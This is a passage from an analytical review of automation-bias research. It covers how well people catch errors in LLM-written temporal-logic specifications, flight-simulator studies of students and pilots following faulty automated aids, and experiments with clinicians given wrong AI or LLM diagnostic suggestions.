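LLMs do write formulas with this kind of fault. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts the errors in an LLM's unsuccessful translations. In 23 cases the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement, and in 32 it left out part of the requirement. Only two errors were in syntax, which software checks automatically. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses the term "silent failures" for formulas that are valid in syntax but wrong in meaning. Somebody has to find these errors by reading the formula. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o wrote a formula that required a system to set an output immediately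 on entering a mode, which the requirement did not demand.

### How well people read temporal logic

Formulas are easier to read than to write, but trained people still make many mistakes reading them. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested both students who had taken classes in linear temporal logic (LTL, the notation used above) and researchers with experience of it.

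| Group | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, written survey | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, written survey | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The researchers chose questions that had exposed misunderstandings in an earlier round, so these rates don't predict how often engineers misread an ordinary specification. The rates seem to favour letting an LLM write the formula and a person read it, but the kinds of error are more informative.

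When writing formulas, participants most often left out an "always" (G). Without it, the rule against a dose immediately after an alarm becomes alarm → X ¬dose, which applies only to the first step of a run. If the alarm first sounds at step 2, the pump can dose at step 3 without violating this formula. Some participants also used the pattern in the faulty bolus formula to express that something happens exactly once. A reviewer with the same misconception would probably approve that formula from an LLM, even after reading it carefully.

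Besides translating a formula, a reviewer has to decide whether everything it allows is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this directly in *STL*. They showed 62 adults a simple game of capture the flag and a specification of how one team could move. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a logic related to LTL that can also express time limits and numerical values. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned extra pay for correct answers.

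Average accuracy was 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. Participants usually judged specifications correctly when they guaranteed a win but incorrectly when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone who checks the bolus formula this way imagines one bolus followed by none, sees that the formula is true in that case, and approves it.

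This experiment did not use an LLM, and nobody had recommended the specifications to the participants. Yet their typical error was to approve something unsafe, so engineers who approve faulty formulas from an LLM are not necessarily showing automation bias.

Participants preferred having the symbols translated into indented English, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy, so the notation cannot be the only difficulty. Familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with scores (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were highly confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts do not necessarily practise checking specifications by hand. They also cite Vinter's earlier experiments with trained users of Z, another formal language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better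 than type of training.

*STL*, a follow-up study by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Fifty-five adults, mostly members of the public, each judged ten specifications for a similar game as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%. A control group simply answered. Two other groups first had to draw routes that met the specification, either three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. The software also showed one of these groups whether each route met the specification.

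Accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% with examples and 67% with examples and feedback, and the differences were not statistically significant. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the analysis left out people who had visibly given up and participants earned two dollars for each correct answer. But with about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The exercise may also have misdirected people's effort, since someone inclined to answer "valid" could draw three winning routes without ever looking for a losing one, even though a single losing route would prove the specification unsafe.

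These participants judged robots in a game, and an engineer who knows infusion pumps would have a better sense of what can go wrong. But real specifications are longer. The formulas in the two studies had between 17 and 97 symbols, and Siu and colleagues describe theirs as simple compared with the rules most mobile robots would need.

Researchers have also asked people to judge formal specifications that LLMs wrote. In the *SpecSyn* (2026) user study, 17 graduate students rated 70 pairs of code and specification without knowing the source of each. The specifications were in ACSL, a language for stating what functions in a C program must do, which all the students had studied. They rated the output of SpecSyn, an LLM-based tool, highly for both clarity and accuracy. Hiding the source is a strength because it prevents raters from favouring or distrusting a machine. But the study measured the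 students' opinions, not whether they caught errors, and a reader who can't see that a specification is too weak will rate it as accurate.

### Not checking and being unable to check

A reviewer can approve a wrong specification because they did not check it or because they checked it and could not recognise the error. The share of reviewers who catch an error is roughly the share who check multiplied by the share of checkers who can recognise it. An experiment that measures only final approvals cannot distinguish a failure to check from a failure to recognise the error.

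Suppose 100 engineers review a specification that contains the faulty bolus formula, and 20 object to it. The experimenters then ask all 100 to find a run that satisfies the formula but contains two boluses. If 80 can do so, ability was not the main problem, because only about a quarter of those 80 can have checked properly the first time. If only 25 can, about 80% of those 25 had probably checked, and the number of objections would have risen only to 25 even if all of them had.

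The follow-up request is flawed because it tells engineers what to look for. Some could find a second bolus when asked but would never have thought of it themselves, just as nobody mentioned the overdose hazard in the user stories. These engineers aren't lazy and can follow the logic, so a list of known hazards might be enough to help them. Experimenters could estimate how many such engineers there are by first asking for any unsafe run that the formula allows, and only then asking about two boluses.

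The signal-detection measures from the modelling experiment also cannot distinguish a student who never looks at a class from one who studies it without understanding the rule, since both would have a low d′. Time spent is similarly ambiguous. In the Florence experiment, students who took longer scored lower, and Broccia and colleagues suspect that the weaker or less motivated ones were slower.

Every student in the Florence experiment worked both with and without the LLM. If the 8% drop is real, a general lack of skill cannot explain it, because the same students did better unaided. They must have used their skill less when ChatGPT was available, or ChatGPT must have misled or distracted them. In the experiments on temporal logic, by contrast, participants had no aid to defer to and were paid for correct answers, but they still did badly. Inability therefore looks like the larger problem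 for formal specifications, at least among people without long experience.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. An engineer who expects to learn little from checking a formula may sensibly spend the time elsewhere. Someone who lacks the skill to spot faults may read twenty formulas, find nothing wrong, and stop reading them. An observer would then see complacency, although the original problem was a lack of skill. Telling that engineer to be more careful, or making them sign each formula, would not teach them what F allows.

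People's ability to check a specification also depends on the form in which they see it. Amster's tool has one LLM translate the formal text back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compare the translation with that requirement. The wording of such a translation matters, since "At some point the pump gives a bolus and never gives another" hides the error in the bolus formula, while "the pump eventually stops giving boluses" exposes it.

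Concrete examples may work better than translations. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts from the idea that people who cannot write temporal logic may still know whether a particular run is acceptable. The user labels example runs, and the method discards every candidate formula inconsistent with those labels. For the two bolus formulas, the example could be a run with boluses at steps 1, 3 and 5. A nurse who has never seen a temporal operator could say that three boluses in a self-test are too many, which would eliminate the faulty formula. This is easier than the task in the experiments by Siu and colleagues, where participants had to think of the bad run themselves.

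The nurse still has to see an example that exposes the error. If every candidate formula limits the size of each bolus but none limits the number per hour, a run with ten boluses in an hour gets the same result under all of them, so a method that looks for disagreements between formulas might not show it to the nurse.

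## Controlled experiments: pilots and students in simulated cockpits

In the experiments on temporal logic, people who approved a bad specification often could not see what was wrong with it. Participants in the aviation experiments could have caught the automated aid's errors, because they knew how to read the instruments and the correct information was on the display. They made mistakes when the aid contradicted that information or omitted it.

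### Students flying with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that tested whether students made more mistakes on a flight simulator when an automated aid monitored the instruments and advised them what to do. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty undergraduates each worked alone at a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. In another, they watched a map and pressed a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a triangle of that colour. The third showed gauges with a red zone at each end. If a pointer entered a red zone, the student had to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. Only half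 the students had an aid, which displayed messages in the last quarter that announced these events and recommended a response.

The eight trials contained 100 events, and the researchers made the aid fail on 12 of them. On six, a gauge went red or the aircraft passed a triangle as usual, but the aid gave no message. A red gauge stayed visibly red for ten seconds before returning to normal. A student who did nothing made an omission error. On the other six, the aid gave a wrong instruction, for example by announcing that a gauge was in the red when it was not. The gauge still showed the correct reading, so a student who followed the instruction made a commission error.

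The experimenters had told the students who used the aid that it could miss events or give faulty information, and that the other instruments were always accurate. All of these students remembered the second point afterwards.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
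| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. In one passage, Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the average in the same report implies 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives an error rate of 41%, matching the 59% figure.

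The result for omission errors is the more convincing of the two because it has a baseline. Both groups faced the same six events, and the students without an aid missed almost none, so the events were not hard to notice. The scoring was lenient for both groups, since any button press counted as noticing the event.

Commission errors have no such baseline, because participants without the aid could not follow its wrong advice. The students might have obeyed a person just as readily.

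The students thought the aid was fallible, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Skitka also writes that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the report show the opposite. Students who estimated that more of its instructions were wrong followed fewer wrong ones (−0.44). This correlation is hard to interpret, because students who checked the gauges would have discovered more of the aid's mistakes.

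### What the aid gained and what it cost

In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students with the automated aid gave about five more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it. Skitka and colleagues write in the published abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

With the aid, students gave 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events, but 2.3 fewer on the unannounced events and 3.9 fewer on the wrong instructions. If every mistake matters equally, the aid was worth having. But if a mistake on one of the 12 failures matters more than about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without it.

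That threshold depends heavily on how often the aid fails. If it failed on one event in a hundred and students behaved as before, a mistake made when the aid fails would have to be about 24 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake to cancel the benefit. Assuming that students behave as before favours the aid, because people may check a more reliable aid less.

### Pilots and a false engine fire

Professional pilots have far more training than these students and more reason to take a fire warning seriously. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

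Aviation Today describes a trial in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The system that alerts crews to engine problems gave a false fire message. During preparation, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

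The pilots could state the rule, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their commission errors, though it may explain why a student leaves Flow Rate in a domain model. The trial is the best evidence in these experiments that trained people can make such errors too.

The simulator result is weaker evidence about how often pilots would shut down a healthy engine on a real flight. A pilot in a simulator may reasonably assume that the researchers staged a fire to see how well the crew handled it. Ignoring a real fire is also worse than stopping a healthy engine. If it were 50 times as bad, shutting down would be the better choice whenever the chance of a fire was above about 2%. But the pilots could have checked the other indicators before deciding, and they later judged their own choice to be the less safe one.

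The false-fire trial also had no comparison group. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and others that had one. When an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, 75% complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. If the groups were otherwise alike, the automated checklist accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points, and pilots would have made the remaining errors without it.

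### Whether the pilots looked

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may not have looked at the other indicators, which Jovchevski and colleagues call "weak" automation bias and regard as a kind of negligence. Or the pilot may have looked at them and believed the message instead, which they call "strong" automation bias and regard as undue deference to the machine. A pilot could also look at the right indicator without taking in what it shows, and neither description fits that case well.

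Interviews cannot establish whether the pilots checked for other signs of fire. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot could therefore say in good faith that other signs had confirmed the fire. Recordings of where pilots looked, or which pages they opened, would be better evidence that they had checked.

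The same problem would arise if an engineer signed a form months later stating that a pump specification had passed review. The signature would record the engineer's belief that the check took place, and the false-fire results give some reason to doubt such beliefs.

Which of the two explanations matters more may depend on how hard the evidence is to reach. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in an early study by Skitka's group, people who believed computers made better decisions were much more likely to follow advice that contradicted the available information. All the relevant data were easy to find in that study. Skitka's group argued that when information takes more effort to obtain, attention and effort matter far more than beliefs about the computer's authority.

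### Steady and changing reliability

An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) examined how people stop monitoring automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed.

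The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

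When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference. The malfunctions were therefore visible enough to anyone watching for them, but people in the main experiment had no attention to spare.

Parasuraman and Manzey built their 2010 review around this kind of result. They argue that manual tasks compete for attention with the automated task. Tracking gets worse as soon as the operator looks away, whereas leaving the automation unwatched usually causes no trouble. The operator therefore learns to check the automation less and misses a malfunction that comes without warning. Parasuraman and Manzey extend this explanation to commission errors, because a person who checks a recommendation only partly, or looks without concentrating, has also withdrawn attention from the evidence.

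According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the review identified influences on automation bias besides attention. It found that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the person's own analysis. Workload, time pressure and the perceived importance of an event also matter.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues would not include an error if an unreasonable workload left the operator no chance to check. The distinction is sensible for deciding whom to blame, but it matters less for predicting errors, since an overloaded reviewer and a deferential one can approve the same bad requirement.

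Competing tasks can't be the whole explanation either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with a single task, such as reading a heart trace with a computer's interpretation beside it.

### Experience, instruction and a second person

Virtually all the pilots obeyed the false fire message, which shows that professional training did not remove the problem. The students followed 65% of their wrong instructions, but none of these experiments gave pilots and students the same task. One dramatic event and six button presses are too different to conclude from these figures that pilots are worse.

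Experience may even increase omission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more susceptible to them than inexperienced ones. One plausible reason is that pilots learn over thousands of uneventful hours to assume that nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert. They practise flying with automation during those hours, but may get little practice in catching its mistakes.

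That finding should be treated with caution because pilot experiments tend to be small. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), for example, reported on a simulator study of 16 pilots. A sample of that size is enough to show that an error is very common, since if all 16 pilots made it, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would start at about 79%. Comparing experienced with inexperienced pilots is much harder. If six of eight experienced pilots and three of eight inexperienced ones erred, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time.

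Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts. They also concluded from the wider literature that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

The second experiment in Skitka's NASA report supports most of this but complicates the point about instructions. It used a shorter version of the same flight task, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and told a second group that they had to. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and instructed them to verify everything.

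Students who were told only that they could verify the instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those ordered to verify followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Those taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Adding the word "Verify" to every message had no effect.

Simply telling students to check did little, but explaining the likely mistakes reduced commission errors by about a third. Students given the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but their conclusion shouldn't be read as showing that instruction is useless.

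The explanation had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all conditions. This makes sense if people need a cue to recall the warning. A wrong instruction on the screen prompts the student to check it, but nothing on the screen signals a missing message. An analyst told that drafts leave things out would have much the same difficulty noticing that the bolus hazard is missing.

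Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. The second student had to help monitor the gauges and the map but also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The result therefore casts doubt on the value of adding a second person who shares the same screen and is busy with something else, but it provides little information about one who examines the evidence separately, without seeing the aid's messages.

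### When looking less often is sensible

An operator can monitor an aid enough and still miss a failure. Watching a reliable aid takes time from other work, so the best policy may be to check it only occasionally, and an operator who does this will miss some failures. This objection applies to any experiment that treats missed failures as proof of complacency.

Suppose a check takes effort t and always reveals a failure, a missed failure does harm L, measured on the same scale, and the aid fails on a share q of events. Checking is worthwhile only if qL is greater than t. The students' aid failed to announce 6% of events, so the harm from a missed event would have to be at least 17 times the effort of a check. For an aid that misses one event in 10,000, the harm would have to be 10,000 times the effort.

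The same reasoning applies to how often an operator glances at a gauge. In the students' task, a gauge stayed red for ten seconds, so someone who looked at it every 17 seconds would see 10/17, or 59%, of the unannounced events. The aided students achieved the same rate, if we treat all six events as gauge events. Whether 17 seconds is too long depends on how serious a missed event is and how much each glance disrupts the tracking. Skitka describes no penalty for either, so we can't work out the best interval.

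Other results from the experiment make it less likely that the students had struck a sensible balance. If they had looked at the gauges less to track better, they should have tracked better than students without the aid, but the difference was not significant. They also reported just as much difficulty and effort. The tracking scores varied widely, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

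The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues poses a further problem for the objection. Constant reliability, which included both a low and a high level, led to worse detection than reliability that alternated between the two. If people were economizing sensibly on attention, they would watch a bad aid more closely, whether or not its performance changed.

The objection also doesn't excuse most commission errors. Someone monitoring for events the aid has missed has to keep looking at everything, whereas a student checking an instruction about one gauge only had to glance at that gauge when the aid gave the instruction. The pilots had more to examine, and delay would have been dangerous in a real fire, but they too knew exactly what to check and where to look.

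The objection limits how far the error rates apply to ordinary flying. The students' aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes. Nobody would certify a cockpit system that failed that often, but researchers need enough failures to measure how participants respond. Frequent failures also give participants a chance to learn that the aid is unreliable and a good reason to check it. Real operators see far fewer failures and might miss a larger share of them, although they also face much worse consequences if they do.

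Pilots who face only one staged failure don't learn to be suspicious, but each supplies only one observation, so the researchers can't tell whether an error was a habit or a one-time lapse. Repeating the false fire warning would not solve this, because a pilot who has just shut down a healthy engine will probably check the other indicators next time.

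## Controlled experiments: clinicians with decision aids and with language models

A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion about one mammogram usually gets no sign of the mistake before reading the next. Medical researchers can therefore test the same professional on many cases with wrong suggestions scattered among them, which the cockpit researchers could not do with a false engine fire. Clinical advice is also harder to check than the advice in the flight tasks, where a glance at a gauge showed whether it was in the red. A doctor may need as much knowledge to judge a suggested diagnosis as to reach one alone.

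### Aids that predate language models

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians warnings, interpretations or recommendations about a patient. In a 2012 review of research on these systems, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed counting only incorrect AI reliance, where wrong advice overturns a right answer, as automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the review's range for automation bias as 6% to 11% across medical specialties.

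They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely, which they credit to the 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. If the increase is relative, as such estimates usually are, clinicians who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice.

Some of the older evidence comes from the treatment of real patients, where clinicians could not have assumed that researchers had staged the errors. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, describe a study of computer readings of heart traces that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% they prescribed drugs the patient did not need.

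Parasuraman and Manzey emphasised the role of competing tasks in automation bias, and Lyell and Coiera drew attention to the difficulty of verifying an aid's output. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found both omission and commission errors, but neither task complexity nor interruptions affected these errors. This is evidence against workload as the whole explanation. It is less of a problem for the verification explanation, because a more complicated case does not necessarily make a particular alert harder to check. A direct test of that explanation would keep the case the same and vary how many steps a prescriber needs to look up the drug.

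### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had invented the system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes and experience in this table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

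| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, radiologists with five months' experience did about as well as those with nearly eleven years. A hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would not learn which of them could catch a wrong suggestion.

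Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had no unaided condition. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with any harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have rated half the mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have rated only 25% correctly, which is possible after five months, right suggestions raised it by 55 points and wrong ones lowered it by only five. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, credits the experiment with strong internal validity. That is fair for the comparison between right and wrong suggestions, but the experiment can't show whether wrong suggestions made readers do worse than they would have done without the aid.

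BI-RADS also has more than two categories, so a radiologist could be wrong without having followed the suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues therefore separately scored how far readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high, which is better evidence of deference than the accuracy figures. The inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced group 2.4 and the very experienced group 1.2.

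A smaller 2026 experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues did have an unaided condition. As Sánchez describes it, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These are omission errors in the strict sense, because the readers could find many of these cancers on their own but found fewer with the aid.

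The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, which provided the kind of evidence that was missing for the pilots. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had failed to mark a cancer. The AI's error apparently changed how they examined the cancer, rather than making them overrule their own judgment after examining it as usual. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and used cases chosen to contain many AI errors.

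The aids can still do more good than harm. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. Readers can do badly on the cancers an AI misses and still find more cancers overall, as long as the AI misses few of the cancers they would have found without it.

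Sánchez also describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues that is close to the two-label test needed to tell anchoring from deference to machines. Physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. So these physicians probably did not defer to machines more than to people. They may have anchored on the advice or respected the adviser, since either could happen under both labels.

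### Pathologists and a number on the screen

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring in the same experiment. They asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with a working AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

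The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. One common test needs at least 25%, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In the 560 aided estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those switches and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 out of 560).

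That rate looks low next to the mammography results, but the 560 estimates include all those for which the AI was right. Participants can make this error only when their first answer is right and the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for one image in five, and participants' first answers were right for about 80% of those. They would have had about 90 opportunities to make the error, and would have made it 42% of the time. A rate per decision helps a hospital predict how many such errors this AI will lead to, but it is a poor measure of how well people resist wrong advice. The 6% to 11% from the older studies has the same weakness if it is also a rate per decision.

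Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. These estimates are rough, and someone who put an image at 27% in the first round could easily put it at 23% two weeks later. A group that did the task twice without AI would have shown how often that happens.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by calculating how much weight participants gave the AI's estimate. In their statistical model, a final estimate was roughly 0.55 times the participant's own earlier estimate plus 0.44 times the AI's. If an image had 20% tumour cells, a pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. This final estimate differs from the AI's but still crosses the threshold for automation bias, so the measures of anchoring and automation bias overlap. An engineer who averages their own figure for a pump's maximum dose with an LLM's could go wrong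 in the same way.

Giving advice a weight of 0.44 can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible for well-meant, independent advice, and that people usually give it only about 0.3. It is more worrying that participants still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less, when it was worse than their own. But the model's estimate of the AI's influence is probably too high. Even someone who ignored the AI would appear to give it some weight, because a fresh estimate and a fairly accurate AI's estimate both tend towards the true percentage.

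There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, final estimates were on average 28 points from the truth under time pressure and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the larger error as more severe bias, but with so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily produce that gap. They have firmer evidence that hurried participants relied slightly more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

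Participants' estimates were still more accurate with the AI, with an average error of about 12 points instead of 14. Yet among those who switched sides to agree with it, 38 lost a right answer and 29 gained one. That difference could be chance, but it illustrates how an aid can improve the average estimate without improving the decisions that depend on it.

### Physicians who consult a language model

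Language models give physicians a diagnosis in fluent prose instead of a category or a percentage. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources. Half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median diagnostic reasoning scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of two points had a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

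GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. If the physicians had obtained answers that good and copied them, they would have scored far higher, so the trial looks more like under-reliance than automation bias. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations. Sticking to a first impression would resemble what people did when they ranked requirements before seeing an LLM's ranking.

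*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors in an LLM's advice affect physicians' diagnoses. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary sources. Half the physicians were given error-free recommendations, while the other half were given recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

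Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points.

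Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The recommendations could not mislead physicians who never opened them, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the overall effect.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors degraded performance by inducing automation bias. But like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no unaided group. Unless the error-free advice was useless, part of the 14-point gap must come from that advice helping one group rather than from errors harming the other. The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour training course helped, because every physician had taken it, but their performance after the course still depended considerably on whether the advice was good.

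### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to measure the missing baseline. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, each played by an LLM. In about half, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the rest, the assistant generated these suggestions but the doctor couldn't see them. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without its help.

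When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was shown and 38.8% if it was hidden. On these figures, doctors would have made about 70% of the matching errors without seeing the suggestion. One reason may be that the assistant had only the conversation to go on, so if a doctor forgot to ask about a crucial symptom, both could reach the same wrong diagnosis.

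The 17-point difference is a sign of over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a fivefold rise in the odds of a matching error.

Overall, doctors who could see the assistant's suggestions had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for those who could not. Their first choice was also right more often, in 57.0% of consultations compared with 47.8%, but this difference was inconclusive. The comparison favours the assistant, because doctors could not use books, websites or other outside help in either condition. At least one author was affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

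Differences in study design help reconcile this result with the one from Goh and colleagues. The American physicians' control group could use its normal references, so GPT-4 had less to add, and the physicians who had GPT-4 needed to decide what to ask it. The Spanish doctors received suggestions without asking and got credit if any of three diagnoses was right, so adding a correct suggestion to the list could raise a doctor's score even if the doctor didn't believe it.

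Other trials have also found benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than both unaided students and the LLM alone. They must have accepted enough of its good answers and corrected enough of its bad ones, or otherwise combined its answers with their own, which the physicians in the GPT-4 trial did not manage to do.

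Specialists also did well in a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical LLM. They judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant invented content. The paper concludes that cardiologists usually identify such content and make fewer errors overall with the LLM's help. The results may differ from those of Qazi and colleagues because AMIE's errors were less serious. The cardiologists often described them as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, whereas Qazi's team inserted errors that were meant to matter. The 6.5% figure also leaves out any invented content that the cardiologists missed.

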